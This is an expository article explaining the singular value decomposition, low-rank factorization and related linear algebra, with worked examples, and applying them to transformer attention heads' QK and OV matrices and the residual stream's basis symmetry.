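# Singular value decomposition and low-rank factorization: from introductory linear algebra to transformer circuits

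## What do the geometric videos teach, and what is a transformer made of?

Linear algebra is the study of vectors and the matrices that transform them. A large language model turns each piece of text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and most of its computation consists of multiplying that vector by one matrix after another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation the trained matrices carry out. They use some linear algebra that introductory courses often reach late or skip, especially the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction.

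Many newcomers to the field learned linear algebra from "Essence of linear algebra", a series of animated videos by Grant Sanderson, who publishes as 3Blue1Brown. The series is good preparation for much of what follows, but it doesn't cover everything.

### The sixteen chapters

The contents page of 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* lists sixteen chapters, fourteen from August and September 2016 and two added later. Chapters 1 and 2 introduce vectors, their combinations and the space they span. Chapters 3 and 4 present a matrix as a motion of space, and matrix multiplication as one motion after another. Chapter 5 moves to three dimensions, and chapter 6 covers the determinant, the factor by which a matrix scales areas or volumes. Chapter 7 covers inverses, column space and null space, chapter 8 covers non-square matrices, and chapter 9 covers dot products. Chapters 10 and 11 are about the cross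 product, and chapter 12 is about Cramer's rule, a formula for solving systems of equations. Chapter 13 explains change of basis, and chapter 14 explains eigenvectors. The last two chapters give a shortcut for finding the eigenvalues of 2-by-2 matrices and introduce abstract vector spaces.

No chapter covers the SVD, low-rank factorization (writing a large matrix as a product of two thin ones) or matrix norms (measures of a matrix's size). By contrast, Strang's short MIT video course gives the SVD its own part, *Singular Values and Singular Vectors* (2020), because the data matrices of machine learning are not square and need "a step beyond eigenvalues".

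Transposes and orthogonal matrices have no chapter either, though both appear briefly. In 3Blue1Brown's *Dot products and duality*, Sanderson tips a vector on its side to get a 1-by-2 matrix. He tips a vector on its side again in *Cross products in the light of linear transformations*, and he doesn't use the word "transpose" in either video. In *Cramer's rule, explained geometrically*, he spends a few paragraphs on orthogonal matrices, under the name "orthonormal transformations", as a special case before the main topic.

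### The basic ideas in two dimensions

A **linear map** keeps the origin fixed and keeps grid lines parallel and evenly spaced. To describe one in the plane, as Sanderson (2016), in *Linear transformations and matrices*, explains, it is enough to record where the two unit vectors along the axes land. Those landing spots are the columns of the matrix. Suppose the first lands on (1, −2) and the second on (3, 0). The vector (−1, 2) then lands on −1 times the first column plus 2 times the second:

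$$\begin{bmatrix}1&3\\-2&0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}-1\\2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}5\\2\end{bmatrix}$$

A matrix product AB means "apply B, then A", and the order matters. A quarter turn counterclockwise takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), and a shear that pushes the top of the plane to the right then takes it to (1, 1). If the shear comes first, it leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and the turn then takes it to (0, 1).

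A **basis** is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to produce every other vector in exactly one way. A vector's coordinates depend on the basis. The vector (3, 1) has coordinates 3 and 1 in the usual basis, but the same vector equals 2·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), so its coordinates are 2 and 1 in the basis of (1, 1) and (1, −1). As 3Blue1Brown's *Change of basis* puts it, "Space itself has no intrinsic grid." A linear map's matrix also depends on the basis. If the columns of P are the new basis vectors, the matrix M becomes P⁻¹MP.

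3Blue1Brown's *Inverse matrices, column space, and null space* defines the **rank** of a matrix as the number of dimensions in its output. The matrix with columns (1, 2) and (2, 4) flattens the plane onto the line through (1, 2), so its rank is 1. It sends every vector along (2, −1) to zero, and the line of those vectors is its null space. *Nonsquare matrices as transformations between dimensions* (Sanderson, 2016), a very short lesson, covers matrices that connect spaces of different dimension. For example, a 3-by-2 matrix takes vectors with two entries to vectors with three, and its outputs fill at most a plane in three-dimensional space.

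The **transpose** of a matrix, written with a raised T, turns its rows into columns. The matrix above, with rows (1, 3) and (−2, 0), becomes the one with rows (1, −2) and (3, 0). Transposing a product reverses the order, so (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ. The transpose is useful for writing dot products. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 4), for example, is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. A dot product is positive when two vectors point in broadly similar directions and zero when they are perpendicular. For column vectors x and y, it is written xᵀy. For matrices, AᵀB contains the dot product of every column of A with every column of B, which Mathigon explains with an example about comparing emails.

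An **orthogonal matrix** R has perpendicular columns of length 1. It therefore preserves lengths and dot products. Its transpose undoes it, so RᵀR is the identity, the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. One example is the matrix with columns (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which rotates vectors by about 53 degrees. Reflections are also orthogonal.

The **outer product** reverses the roles in a dot product. A column times a row gives a whole matrix:

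$$uv^T=\begin{bmatrix}1\\2\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}3&4\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}3&4\\6&8\end{bmatrix}$$

Multiplying the matrix uvᵀ by a vector x gives u scaled by the dot product of v and x. For x = (1, 1), the dot product is 7 and the output is (7, 14). Every output is a multiple of u, so the matrix has rank 1, and every rank-1 matrix can be written in this form.

An **eigenvector** of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix keeps on its own line, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. In 3Blue1Brown's *Eigenvectors and eigenvalues*, the main example is the matrix with columns (3, 0) and (1, 2), which triples (1, 0) and doubles (1, −1). With those two vectors as the basis, the matrix has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which makes it easy to work with. Not every matrix has such a basis. A quarter turn has no real eigenvectors, and a shear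 has only one line of them.

Sanderson works mostly in the plane, but he says in 3Blue1Brown's *Three-dimensional linear transformations* that the core ideas carry over to higher dimensions. This is true of the definitions above, so they also apply to language models, which have many more dimensions.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. This description follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), including its convention that vectors are columns and matrices multiply them from the left. Some works write vectors as rows, which transposes every matrix and reverses the order of every product. The sizes are those of the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

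The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000. The embedding matrix W_E has one column of 768 numbers per token, and looking up a token means picking out its column. Each token position has a running vector called the *residual stream*, which starts as that column. Every later layer adds its output to this vector. Researchers say that a layer "reads" from the stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes" to it when it adds a result back.

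Layers come in two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions. Here it contains 12 attention heads working in parallel, each with its own four matrices. A head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from the stream x at each position: a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The head divides the scores by the square root of 64 to keep the numbers stable, and ignores positions later than the query's. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. The head averages the values with these weights, and W_O maps the average back to 768 numbers.

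In a toy example, the stream has two dimensions and the head's interior has one, with W_Q = [1 0], W_K = [0 1], W_V = [1 1] and W_O the column (0, 1). Position 1 holds (1, 2) and position 2 holds (2, 0). The query at position 2 is 2, and the keys are 2 and 0, so the scores are 4 and 0. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.98 and 0.02. The values are 3 and 2, and their weighted average is about 2.98. The head therefore adds (0, 2.98) to the stream at position 2, which becomes (2, 2.98). Because the interior has only one dimension, the head can write only along a single line for any input, and W_O makes that line the second axis.

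The other kind of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix W_in to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a nonlinear function, GeLU, to each entry and multiplies the result by W_out to return to the stream. GeLU sends strongly negative numbers close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. After the last layer, the unembedding W_U turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

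| Matrix | Shape | Smallest GPT-2 | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | d_model × vocabulary | 768 × about 50,000 | token to stream |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V | d_head × d_model | 64 × 768 | stream to query, key, value |
| W_O | d_model × d_head | 768 × 64 | head's result to stream |
| W_in | d_mlp × d_model | 3,072 × 768 | stream to MLP entries |
| W_out | d_model × d_mlp | 768 × 3,072 | MLP entries to stream |
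| W_U | vocabulary × d_model | about 50,000 × 768 | stream to logits |

This leaves out constant offsets, the encoding of word order, and a normalization step before each read.

### Why the residual stream has no preferred basis

The architecture alone gives no reason to expect any single number in the residual stream, such as the 217th, to stand for anything.

If we multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by an orthogonal matrix R on the left, each stream vector x becomes Rx. If we also multiply every matrix W that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the right, the rotations cancel and each read gives WRᵀRx = Wx. The model therefore produces the same logits from different coordinates. For example, in two dimensions, applying the row [2 −1] to the vector (3, 2) gives 4. After a quarter turn, the vector is (−2, 3) and the row is [1 2], and the result is still 4.

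Normalization complicates this a little. RMSNorm, a common form, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Rotations don't change that quantity, so, as *ARO* (2026) explains, the argument still holds as long as every layer shares the same R. Layer normalization, the older form, also subtracts the average entry and multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and both operations depend on the coordinates. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the argument by training a transformer with a version of RMSNorm that has one shared gain, then rotating all its matrices at random. The rotation changed the loss, which had been about 3.02, by less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starts.

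Separately trained copies of a model also support the argument. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model, and reports that a dictionary of directions fitted to one copy failed on another, with negative explained variance. Applying a single rotation between the two copies raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Trained models nevertheless have special coordinates. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. Randomly rotating the same activations made the extremes disappear, as expected if they lay along the axes. Replacing layer normalization did not remove them, and experiments with rotations during training suggested that rounding errors were not the cause. The main remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used training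 algorithm that scales each weight's update separately and so depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

Later work supports the suspicion. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains that if you rotate the parameters, train, and rotate back, plain gradient descent yields the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam yields a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the effect on a small fitting task with a matrix in factored form. Rotating the inner basis changed gradient descent's answer by less than one part in 10¹⁵, and Adam's by about a third of its size. These results are consistent with the comparison of separately trained copies, because the coordinates Adam makes special can differ from copy to copy.

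The architecture has this symmetry, but training breaks it somewhat. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also lists the gains and Adam as exceptions. Queries, keys and values have no preferred basis either, but the entries inside an MLP do, because GeLU acts on each one separately. To study the residual stream, an analyst needs tools whose results do not depend on the choice of axes.

### One head in one line

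With x_i for the stream at position i, the output of a head there is

$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^TW_Q^TW_Kx_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

A viewer of the series can read much of the left-hand formula. W_O W_V x_j applies one map after another, as in chapter 4, and the sum is a linear combination, as in chapter 2. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues use harder notation, writing the whole operation as (A ⊗ W_O W_V)·x. The symbol ⊗ is a tensor product, which has no chapter in the series. Here it means that A mixes positions while W_O W_V acts on the vector at each position.

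The expression inside the softmax is also less familiar. It has a matrix between two vectors and evaluates to a number, whereas in chapter 3 a matrix maps one vector to another. The expression is just the dot product of a query and a key, (W_Q x_i)ᵀ(W_K x_j), but you need the rule for transposing a product to see this.

Sanderson's later videos on neural networks fill part of the gap. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson, 2024) covers queries, keys and softmax, and uses the sizes of GPT-3, which has 12,288 dimensions in its residual stream and 128 in each head. A full matrix mapping the stream to itself would need about 151 million parameters per head. Factoring it into two thin matrices reduces this to about 3.1 million, and Sanderson calls the resulting map a "low-rank transformation".

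The phrase is mentioned only briefly, but it raises harder questions. In the smallest GPT-2, W_O W_V is a 768-by-768 matrix of rank at most 64. Chapter 7 covers enough to show that the matrix maps at least 704 dimensions of input to zero, but it doesn't explain how to rank the remaining directions or find where the head sends each one.

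## What does the singular value decomposition show that eigenvectors do not?

The singular value decomposition ranks a matrix's input directions by how strongly the matrix scales them, and pairs each one with the direction of its output. It writes a matrix M as a sum of rank-1 matrices:

$$M=s_1u_1v_1^T+s_2u_2v_2^T+\dots+s_ru_rv_r^T$$

To apply one term to a vector x, take the dot product of x with v_i, multiply it by s_i, and scale u_i by the result. Textbooks call v_i a right singular vector and u_i a left singular vector, but the names *read direction* and *write direction* are more descriptive. The number s_i is a *singular value*. All the directions have length 1. The read directions are mutually orthogonal (perpendicular), and so are the write directions. The singular values run from largest to smallest. The number of terms, r, is the rank of M. Terms with a singular value of zero would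 add nothing, so the sum omits them, although lists of singular values often include the zeros.

Here is a small case:

$$\begin{bmatrix}6&8\\4&-3\end{bmatrix}=10\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{bmatrix}+5\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{bmatrix}$$

For the input (2, 1), the dot product with the first read direction is 2, so the first term outputs (20, 0). The dot product with the second is 1, so the second term outputs (0, 5). The total is (20, 5), the same result as direct multiplication. The eigenvalues of this matrix are about 8.73 and −5.73, and its eigenvectors are about 75 degrees apart. The eigenvalues alone don't show that the matrix stretches some vectors tenfold.

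*Some ML-Related Math I Now Understand Better* derives the same formula from a list of desired properties. A single rank-1 term is easy to understand, but most matrices need a sum of several. Ideally, the terms read from perpendicular directions (no "double read"), write to perpendicular directions (no "double write"), and are as few as possible. A matrix of rank r needs at least r rank-1 terms, and the SVD uses exactly r.

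A matrix can be split into rank-1 terms in many ways, but the SVD's perpendicular directions let you judge the size of each term separately. If you split the matrix above by columns instead, then for the input (2, 1) the first column contributes (12, 8) and the second contributes (8, −3). Their squared lengths add up to 208 + 73 = 281, but the squared length of the total is 425, because the two contributions point partly the same way. The SVD's two contributions are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 400 and 25, add up to 425.

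An MLP layer has a similar layout. Each row of W_in is a direction that one entry reads, and the matching column of W_out is the direction that this entry writes. But GeLU comes between the two matrices, and the smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 read directions and 3,072 write directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions in either set cannot all be perpendicular to each other.

Software usually returns the decomposition as three matrices, M = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are the write directions, the columns of V are the read directions, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is easy to mix up U and V. In MathWorks' *Bug Report Revives Interest in SVD Option of Eigshow* (2016), Cleve Moler corrects a sentence in his textbook that swapped them, and admits that he has to think carefully about which is which every time. The words "left" and "right" don't help much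 because, as *Singular Value Decomposition as Simply as Possible* points out, they refer to positions in the formula, while diagrams tend to put the inputs, and so the right singular vectors, on the left.

### Why every matrix has one

A short proof builds the decomposition one direction at a time. The first direction, v₁, is a unit input vector whose output is as long as possible. Such a vector exists because the output's length varies continuously over the unit sphere, which is closed and bounded. The length of this output is s₁, and dividing the output by s₁ gives u₁. The same search among unit vectors perpendicular to v₁ gives v₂, s₂ and u₂. The search repeats among unit vectors perpendicular to all the earlier choices until M sends every such vector to zero.

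*Singular Value Decomposition Part 2* (2016) uses the same search to summarize data. If each row of a matrix is a data point, the unit vector with the longest output gives the best one-dimensional approximation to the points. Maximizing the squared length gives the same answer and is easier to work with.

The search guarantees that the read directions are perpendicular. It also guarantees that the singular values never increase, because each search covers only some of the candidates from the one before. It doesn't ask for perpendicular outputs, so these need an argument. Suppose that Mv₁ and Mv₂ were not perpendicular. Tilt v₁ towards v₂ by a small angle θ to get w = cos θ v₁ + sin θ v₂, which still has length 1. Its output has squared length

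$$|Mw|^2=\cos^2\theta\,|Mv_1|^2+2\sin\theta\cos\theta\,(Mv_1\cdot Mv_2)+\sin^2\theta\,|Mv_2|^2$$

For small θ, this is s₁² plus 2θ(Mv₁·Mv₂), plus terms of order θ². If the dot product were not zero, a small tilt in the right direction would make the output longer than s₁. But s₁ is already the longest possible output length, so the dot product must be zero. The same argument works for any later pair, because a vector tilted from v_i towards a later v_j is still perpendicular to all the vectors chosen before v_i.

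The matrix from the first example sends (1, 0) to (6, 4), which has length about 7.21, and (0, 1) to (8, −3). The dot product of these outputs is 36, not zero, so (1, 0) cannot be the direction of greatest stretch. Tilting it towards (0, 1) by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, raises the length of the output to about 7.70. With further tilting, the length grows to a maximum of 10 at (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees from (1, 0).

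*Singular Value Decomposition as Simply as Possible* gives the last step of the derivation for two dimensions. Because v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, any x equals (v₁·x)v₁ + (v₂·x)v₂. Since Mv₁ = s₁u₁ and Mv₂ = s₂u₂, applying M to both sides gives Mx = s₁(v₁·x)u₁ + s₂(v₂·x)u₂. This holds for every x, so M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ. The same argument works in higher dimensions, with more terms in the sum, and M does not have to be square.

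### The eigenvectors of MᵀM

People who know about eigenvectors can find the same directions without a search. *SVD Interlude* starts by asking whether we can choose perpendicular inputs whose outputs are also perpendicular. The dot product of two outputs is

$$(Mv_i)^T(Mv_j)=v_i^TM^TMv_j$$

If v_j is a unit eigenvector of MᵀM with eigenvalue λ, the dot product of Mv_i and Mv_j is λ times the dot product of v_i and v_j, so it is zero whenever v_i and v_j are perpendicular. Setting i equal to j shows that λ is the squared length of Mv_j, so each eigenvalue of MᵀM is a squared singular value of M.

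This method always works because MᵀM is *symmetric*, meaning equal to its own transpose. By the spectral theorem, every symmetric matrix of real numbers has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. In the first example, MᵀM has rows (52, 36) and (36, 73). It sends (0.6, 0.8) to (60, 80), which is 100 times the original vector, and 100 is the square of the singular value 10.

The read-and-write picture explains why the read directions v_i are eigenvectors of MᵀM. Transposing s u vᵀ gives s v uᵀ, so Mᵀ reads where M writes and writes where M reads. Given v_i, M writes s_i u_i, and Mᵀ then reads along u_i and writes s_i² v_i. *Some ML-Related Math I Now Understand Better* explains that the terms don't interfere with each other because there are no double reads or double writes. In the same way, the write directions u_i are eigenvectors of MMᵀ.

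To undo an invertible matrix, you take the output's component along each u_i, divide it by s_i, and write the result along v_i. Small singular values amplify errors in this process. If s_i is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the output along u_i becomes an error of 0.1 in the recovered input. If s_i is zero, the matrix deletes the input's component along v_i, and you can't recover it from the output.

For some matrices, the SVD adds nothing to the eigenvectors and eigenvalues. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors that serve as both its input and output directions, up to sign. If none of its eigenvalues is negative, these eigenvectors and eigenvalues form an SVD. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) triples (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, and its singular values are the same.

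When a symmetric matrix has a negative eigenvalue, its singular value decomposition differs slightly from its eigendecomposition. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) triples (1, 1) and reverses (1, −1). Its eigenvalues are 3 and −1, but its singular values are 3 and 1, and its second write direction is its second read direction with the sign flipped. If a matrix is not symmetric, at least one of its write directions must differ from the corresponding read direction. A transformer's architecture does not force a head's W_O W_V to be symmetric.

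The product MᵀM also appears in statistics. Take the four data points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose average is zero, as the rows of a matrix X. The singular values of X are 6 and 2, and its read directions lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Squaring the singular values and dividing by the number of points gives 9 and 1, the variances of the data along those two directions. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to summarize data, finds these directions. The SVD of a weight matrix instead gives the factor by which the matrix would scale each read direction, whether or not the model's inputs ever point that way.

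### Three matrices that eigenvectors describe badly

The shear matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has eigenvectors only along the horizontal axis, with eigenvalue 1. This means the shear leaves horizontal vectors unchanged, but the eigenvectors give little information about what it does to other vectors.

The singular values of the shear are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). These eigenvalues solve λ² − 3λ + 1 = 0 and are about 2.618 and 0.382, so the singular values are about 1.618 and 0.618, the golden ratio and its reciprocal. The first read direction is about (0.526, 0.851), 58 degrees above the horizontal. The shear stretches vectors in this direction by 1.618 and writes the result along (0.851, 0.526), at 32 degrees. The second term reads along (−0.851, 0.526), scales by 0.618, and writes along (−0.526, 0.851).

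The shear turns an upright square into a slanted parallelogram. If you first turn the square so that its sides lie along the two read directions, the shear makes it a rectangle. *Singular Value Decomposition as Simply as Possible* calls this the geometric essence of the SVD. If the turned square has sides of length 1, the rectangle is 1.618 long and 0.618 wide. A circle of radius 1 becomes an ellipse whose longest and shortest radii are the same two numbers. The area does not change, because 1.618 times 0.618 is 1. For any square matrix, the product of the singular values equals the absolute value of the determinant.

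A rotation of the plane has no real eigenvectors, unless the angle is a half turn or a full turn. Its singular values are both 1, because it preserves every length. You can choose any two perpendicular unit vectors as the read directions, and the write directions are the same two vectors after the rotation.

The third case is the closest to what an attention head might do:

$$\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\5&0\end{bmatrix}=5\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix}$$

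The matrix with rows (0, 0) and (5, 0) multiplies the first coordinate by 5, moves it into the second position, and discards the old second coordinate. For example, it sends (2, 7) to (0, 10). Both its eigenvalues are zero, and its only eigenvectors are the vertical ones, which it sends to zero. The eigenvalues therefore don't show the multiplication by 5 or the move to the second position. The SVD has a single term, with a singular value of 5, that describes the whole operation.

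The same thing can happen in 768 dimensions. If a head's W_O W_V reads from one set of directions in the residual stream and writes only to directions perpendicular to all of them, applying the matrix twice gives zero, because the first output has no component in the directions the matrix reads from. All its eigenvalues are therefore zero, however large its outputs are.

Eigenvalues are better for predicting what happens when you apply the same matrix repeatedly. The 2-by-2 matrix above gives zero when applied twice, which follows from its zero eigenvalues but not from its singular values, 5 and 0. Squaring a matrix always squares its eigenvalues, but not always its singular values. The shear's largest singular value is about 1.618, whose square is about 2.618, but applying the shear twice gives a largest singular value of about 2.414. Some of the possible stretching is lost because the first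 shear's strongest output is at 32 degrees, while the second responds most strongly to inputs at 58 degrees. In a standard transformer, a vector passes through each layer once, with other additions in between, so analysts often want to know the effect of a single application.

### Two bases instead of one

The eigenvector method and the SVD both try to find coordinates in which a matrix becomes diagonal. With eigenvectors, the same basis has to serve for inputs and outputs, as in the formula P⁻¹MP. The SVD allows two different bases, one on each side:

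$$U^TMV=\Sigma$$

The SVD exists for every matrix because it can use different bases for the inputs and outputs, while many matrices have too few eigenvectors to form a basis. *SVD in action*, a web page with an interactive picture of 2-by-2 matrices, describes the idea as "a human-friendly coordinate system for matrices". *Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates* explains it in terms of a physical system. If you describe the inputs and outputs in the right way, each output number depends on only one input number.

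Using two bases also lets the decomposition handle non-square matrices. An eigenvector has to stay on its own line, which makes no sense if the input has two entries and the output has three. Take the 3-by-2 matrix with columns (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1). It sends (1, 1) to (2, 0, 2), which is twice as long, and (1, −1) to (0, 2, 0), which is about 1.414 times as long. The two inputs are perpendicular and so are the two outputs, so the singular values are 2 and about 1.414. The matrix can't produce any output along (1, 0, −1), the remaining perpendicular direction.

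Many explanations describe M = UΣVᵀ as three motions: rotate, scale, rotate. Multiplying by Vᵀ turns the read directions onto the coordinate axes, Σ scales along the axes, and U turns the axes onto the write directions. The shear is a clockwise turn of 58 degrees, then a horizontal stretch by a factor of 1.618 and a vertical squeeze by a factor of 0.618, then a counterclockwise turn of 32 degrees. In general, one or both turns may include a reflection. This description suits someone who has learned to see matrices as motions of space, and it makes the ellipse easy to picture.

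The description in terms of two rotations is less helpful for a 768-by-768 matrix M of rank 64. In the full decomposition, U and V each have 768 columns, 704 of which correspond to singular values of zero. Those 704 can be any vectors that complete the orthonormal basis, and they don't affect M, but the rotations still include them. The read-and-write sum has only 64 terms, all of which contribute to M.

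A reader commenting on an online analysis that applied the SVD to GPT-2's weight matrices doubted that singular vectors could show anything interesting. For symmetric matrices they are just the eigenvectors, and the matrix only multiplies an eigenvector by a constant. The reader saw this as inaction when the constant is positive. The reader's example was the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), which keeps one singular direction and deletes the other. To the reader, the interesting part seemed to happen away from those directions, because the matrix sends both (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (1, 0).

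The matrix has one term, which reads along (1, 0) and writes along (1, 0). The two inputs differ only along (0, 1), which the matrix does not read, so they have the same dot product with the read direction and give the same output.

The reader later withdrew the objection. A user called zfurman, in the online community of the AI research group EleutherAI, had explained the SVD as a list of where a matrix reads and where it writes, in decreasing order of importance. The reader found this much better than the rotate-scale-rotate picture they had learned, and said that intuitions about eigenvectors had misled them. *Some ML-Related Math I Now Understand Better* also thanks zfurman for the core idea. One person's experience doesn't show that most learners make the same mistake, but it is a natural one for someone whose course ended with eigenvectors, because an eigenvector's input and output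 lie on the same line and there is no need to distinguish reading from writing.

### Signs and near ties

A matrix determines its singular values uniquely, but not the signs of its singular vectors. Reversing both u_i and v_i leaves the term unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. In the first example, the leading term could also read along (−0.6, −0.8) and write along (−1, 0). For the input (2, 1), the dot product would then be −2, and the output would still be (20, 0).

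The two signs must change together, because reversing only the write direction would change the output to (−20, 0), which is a different matrix's output. The sign of a single singular vector therefore has no meaning on its own, and two programs may return opposite signs for the same matrix. The pairing does have meaning, since an input along v_i gives an output along u_i, and an input along −v_i gives an output along −u_i. An analyst interpreting a singular vector should therefore look at both its positive and negative directions.

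Equal singular values create more freedom. If s₁ and s₂ are the same, you can rotate v₁ and v₂ within their plane by any angle, as long as you rotate u₁ and u₂ by the same angle in theirs. In matrix form, two rotations R and Rᵀ cancel:

$$s\,[u_1\;u_2]\begin{bmatrix}v_1^T\\v_2^T\end{bmatrix}=s\,\bigl([u_1\;u_2]\,R\bigr)\left(R^T\begin{bmatrix}v_1^T\\v_2^T\end{bmatrix}\right)$$

This is why any perpendicular pair works for a rotation matrix.

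Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near ties cause a similar problem because small changes to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors by a large angle. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 1) has singular vectors along the axes. Replacing each zero with 0.01 rotates them by about 32 degrees, while the singular values hardly change, moving from 1.01 and 1 to about 1.016 and 0.994. If the first entry were 2, the same change would rotate the vectors by only about 0.6 degrees.

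When two singular values are nearly equal, the plane spanned by their singular vectors can be stable even if the vectors themselves are not. For example, if a 3×3 matrix has singular values of 10, 1.01 and 1, a small change to the matrix can mix the second and third read directions, but it barely tilts the plane they span, because the first singular value is so much larger. The sum of the second and third terms is also much more stable than either term separately. It is therefore safer to interpret the plane than either vector alone when their singular values are this close.

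## Why is each attention head described by two low-rank matrices?

An attention head has four weight matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, but its behavior depends on them only through two products. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a head by its OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, and its QK matrix, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. The OV matrix determines what the head writes when it attends to a position, and the QK matrix determines how strongly one position attends to another.

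### From four matrices to two

In the usual order of steps, a head averages its value vectors with the attention weights A_ij before it applies W_O:

$$v_j=W_Vx_j,\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}v_j,\qquad h(x)_i=W_Or_i$$

The last step multiplies a weighted sum by a matrix. Matrix multiplication is linear, so you get the same answer if you multiply each term first and add afterwards. W_O can therefore move inside the sum:

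$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

This is harder to see in standard code, which stacks the results of all 12 heads into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a single 768-by-768 output matrix. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns, one per head. For example, if two heads of width 1 produce the results 2 and 3, and one row of the shared matrix is [5 7], the product is 5·2 + 7·3. Each term comes from one head, so the heads contribute independently and the layer adds their outputs.

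The QK matrix comes from writing out the transposed query in the attention score:

$$(W_Qx_i)^T(W_Kx_j)=x_i^TW_Q^TW_Kx_j=x_i^TW_{QK}\,x_j$$

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) found this second merger less obvious than the first. A head has to extract something from both positions before it can compare them, so W_Q and W_K both seemed necessary.

Here is a toy head with a three-dimensional stream and a one-dimensional interior. Its matrices are W_V = [1 0 0], W_O = (0, 2, 0)ᵀ, W_Q = [0 1 0] and W_K = [0 0 1], and the two products are

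$$W_{OV}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_{QK}=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}$$

The OV matrix reads the first coordinate, doubles it and writes the result into the second. Suppose position 1 holds (4, 1, 2) and position 2 holds (8, 3, 1). To compute position 2's attention score for position 1, the QK matrix multiplies the second coordinate of position 2 by the third coordinate of position 1, which gives 3·2 = 6. Its score for itself is 3·1 = 3. Softmax turns these scores into weights of about 0.95 on position 1 and 0.05 on position 2.

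In the usual order, the values are 4 and 8, their weighted average is about 4.2, and W_O maps this to about (0, 8.4, 0). Applying the OV matrix to each position first gives (0, 8, 0) and (0, 16, 0), and their weighted average is also about (0, 8.4, 0).

### A map and a scoring rule

The two products have the same shape but different uses. The OV matrix takes a vector and returns a vector, so its SVD is a list of read and write directions. The SVD of the toy head's OV matrix has one term, which reads along (1, 0, 0), multiplies by 2 and writes along (0, 1, 0).

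The QK matrix takes two vectors and returns a number. Mathematicians call this a *bilinear form*, because the result is linear in each vector separately. Substituting the SVD into the score gives

$$x_i^TW_{QK}\,x_j=\sum_k s_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

The matrix reads along u_k at the attending position and along v_k at the attended one, and writes nothing. A term raises the score when the two dot products have the same sign, even if both are negative. The score also depends on which position attends to which. Swapping the two positions' roles in the toy example lowers the score from 6 to 1.

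McCormick calls W_QK x_j the "pattern" of an earlier position j, and W_OV x_j its "message". The head takes the dot product of the current position's stream vector with each pattern, then adds up the messages in proportion to how well their patterns match. Because a dot product depends on length as well as angle, a long pattern vector can score highly even when it is not perfectly aligned with the stream vector.

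Softmax keeps the two matrices from merging into one. The attention weights depend only on the QK matrix and the residual stream, and once they are fixed, the rest of the head is linear. In a thought experiment, Elhage and colleagues run a model once, save its attention weights, and run it again with those weights held constant. If the model has only attention layers, and you ignore normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

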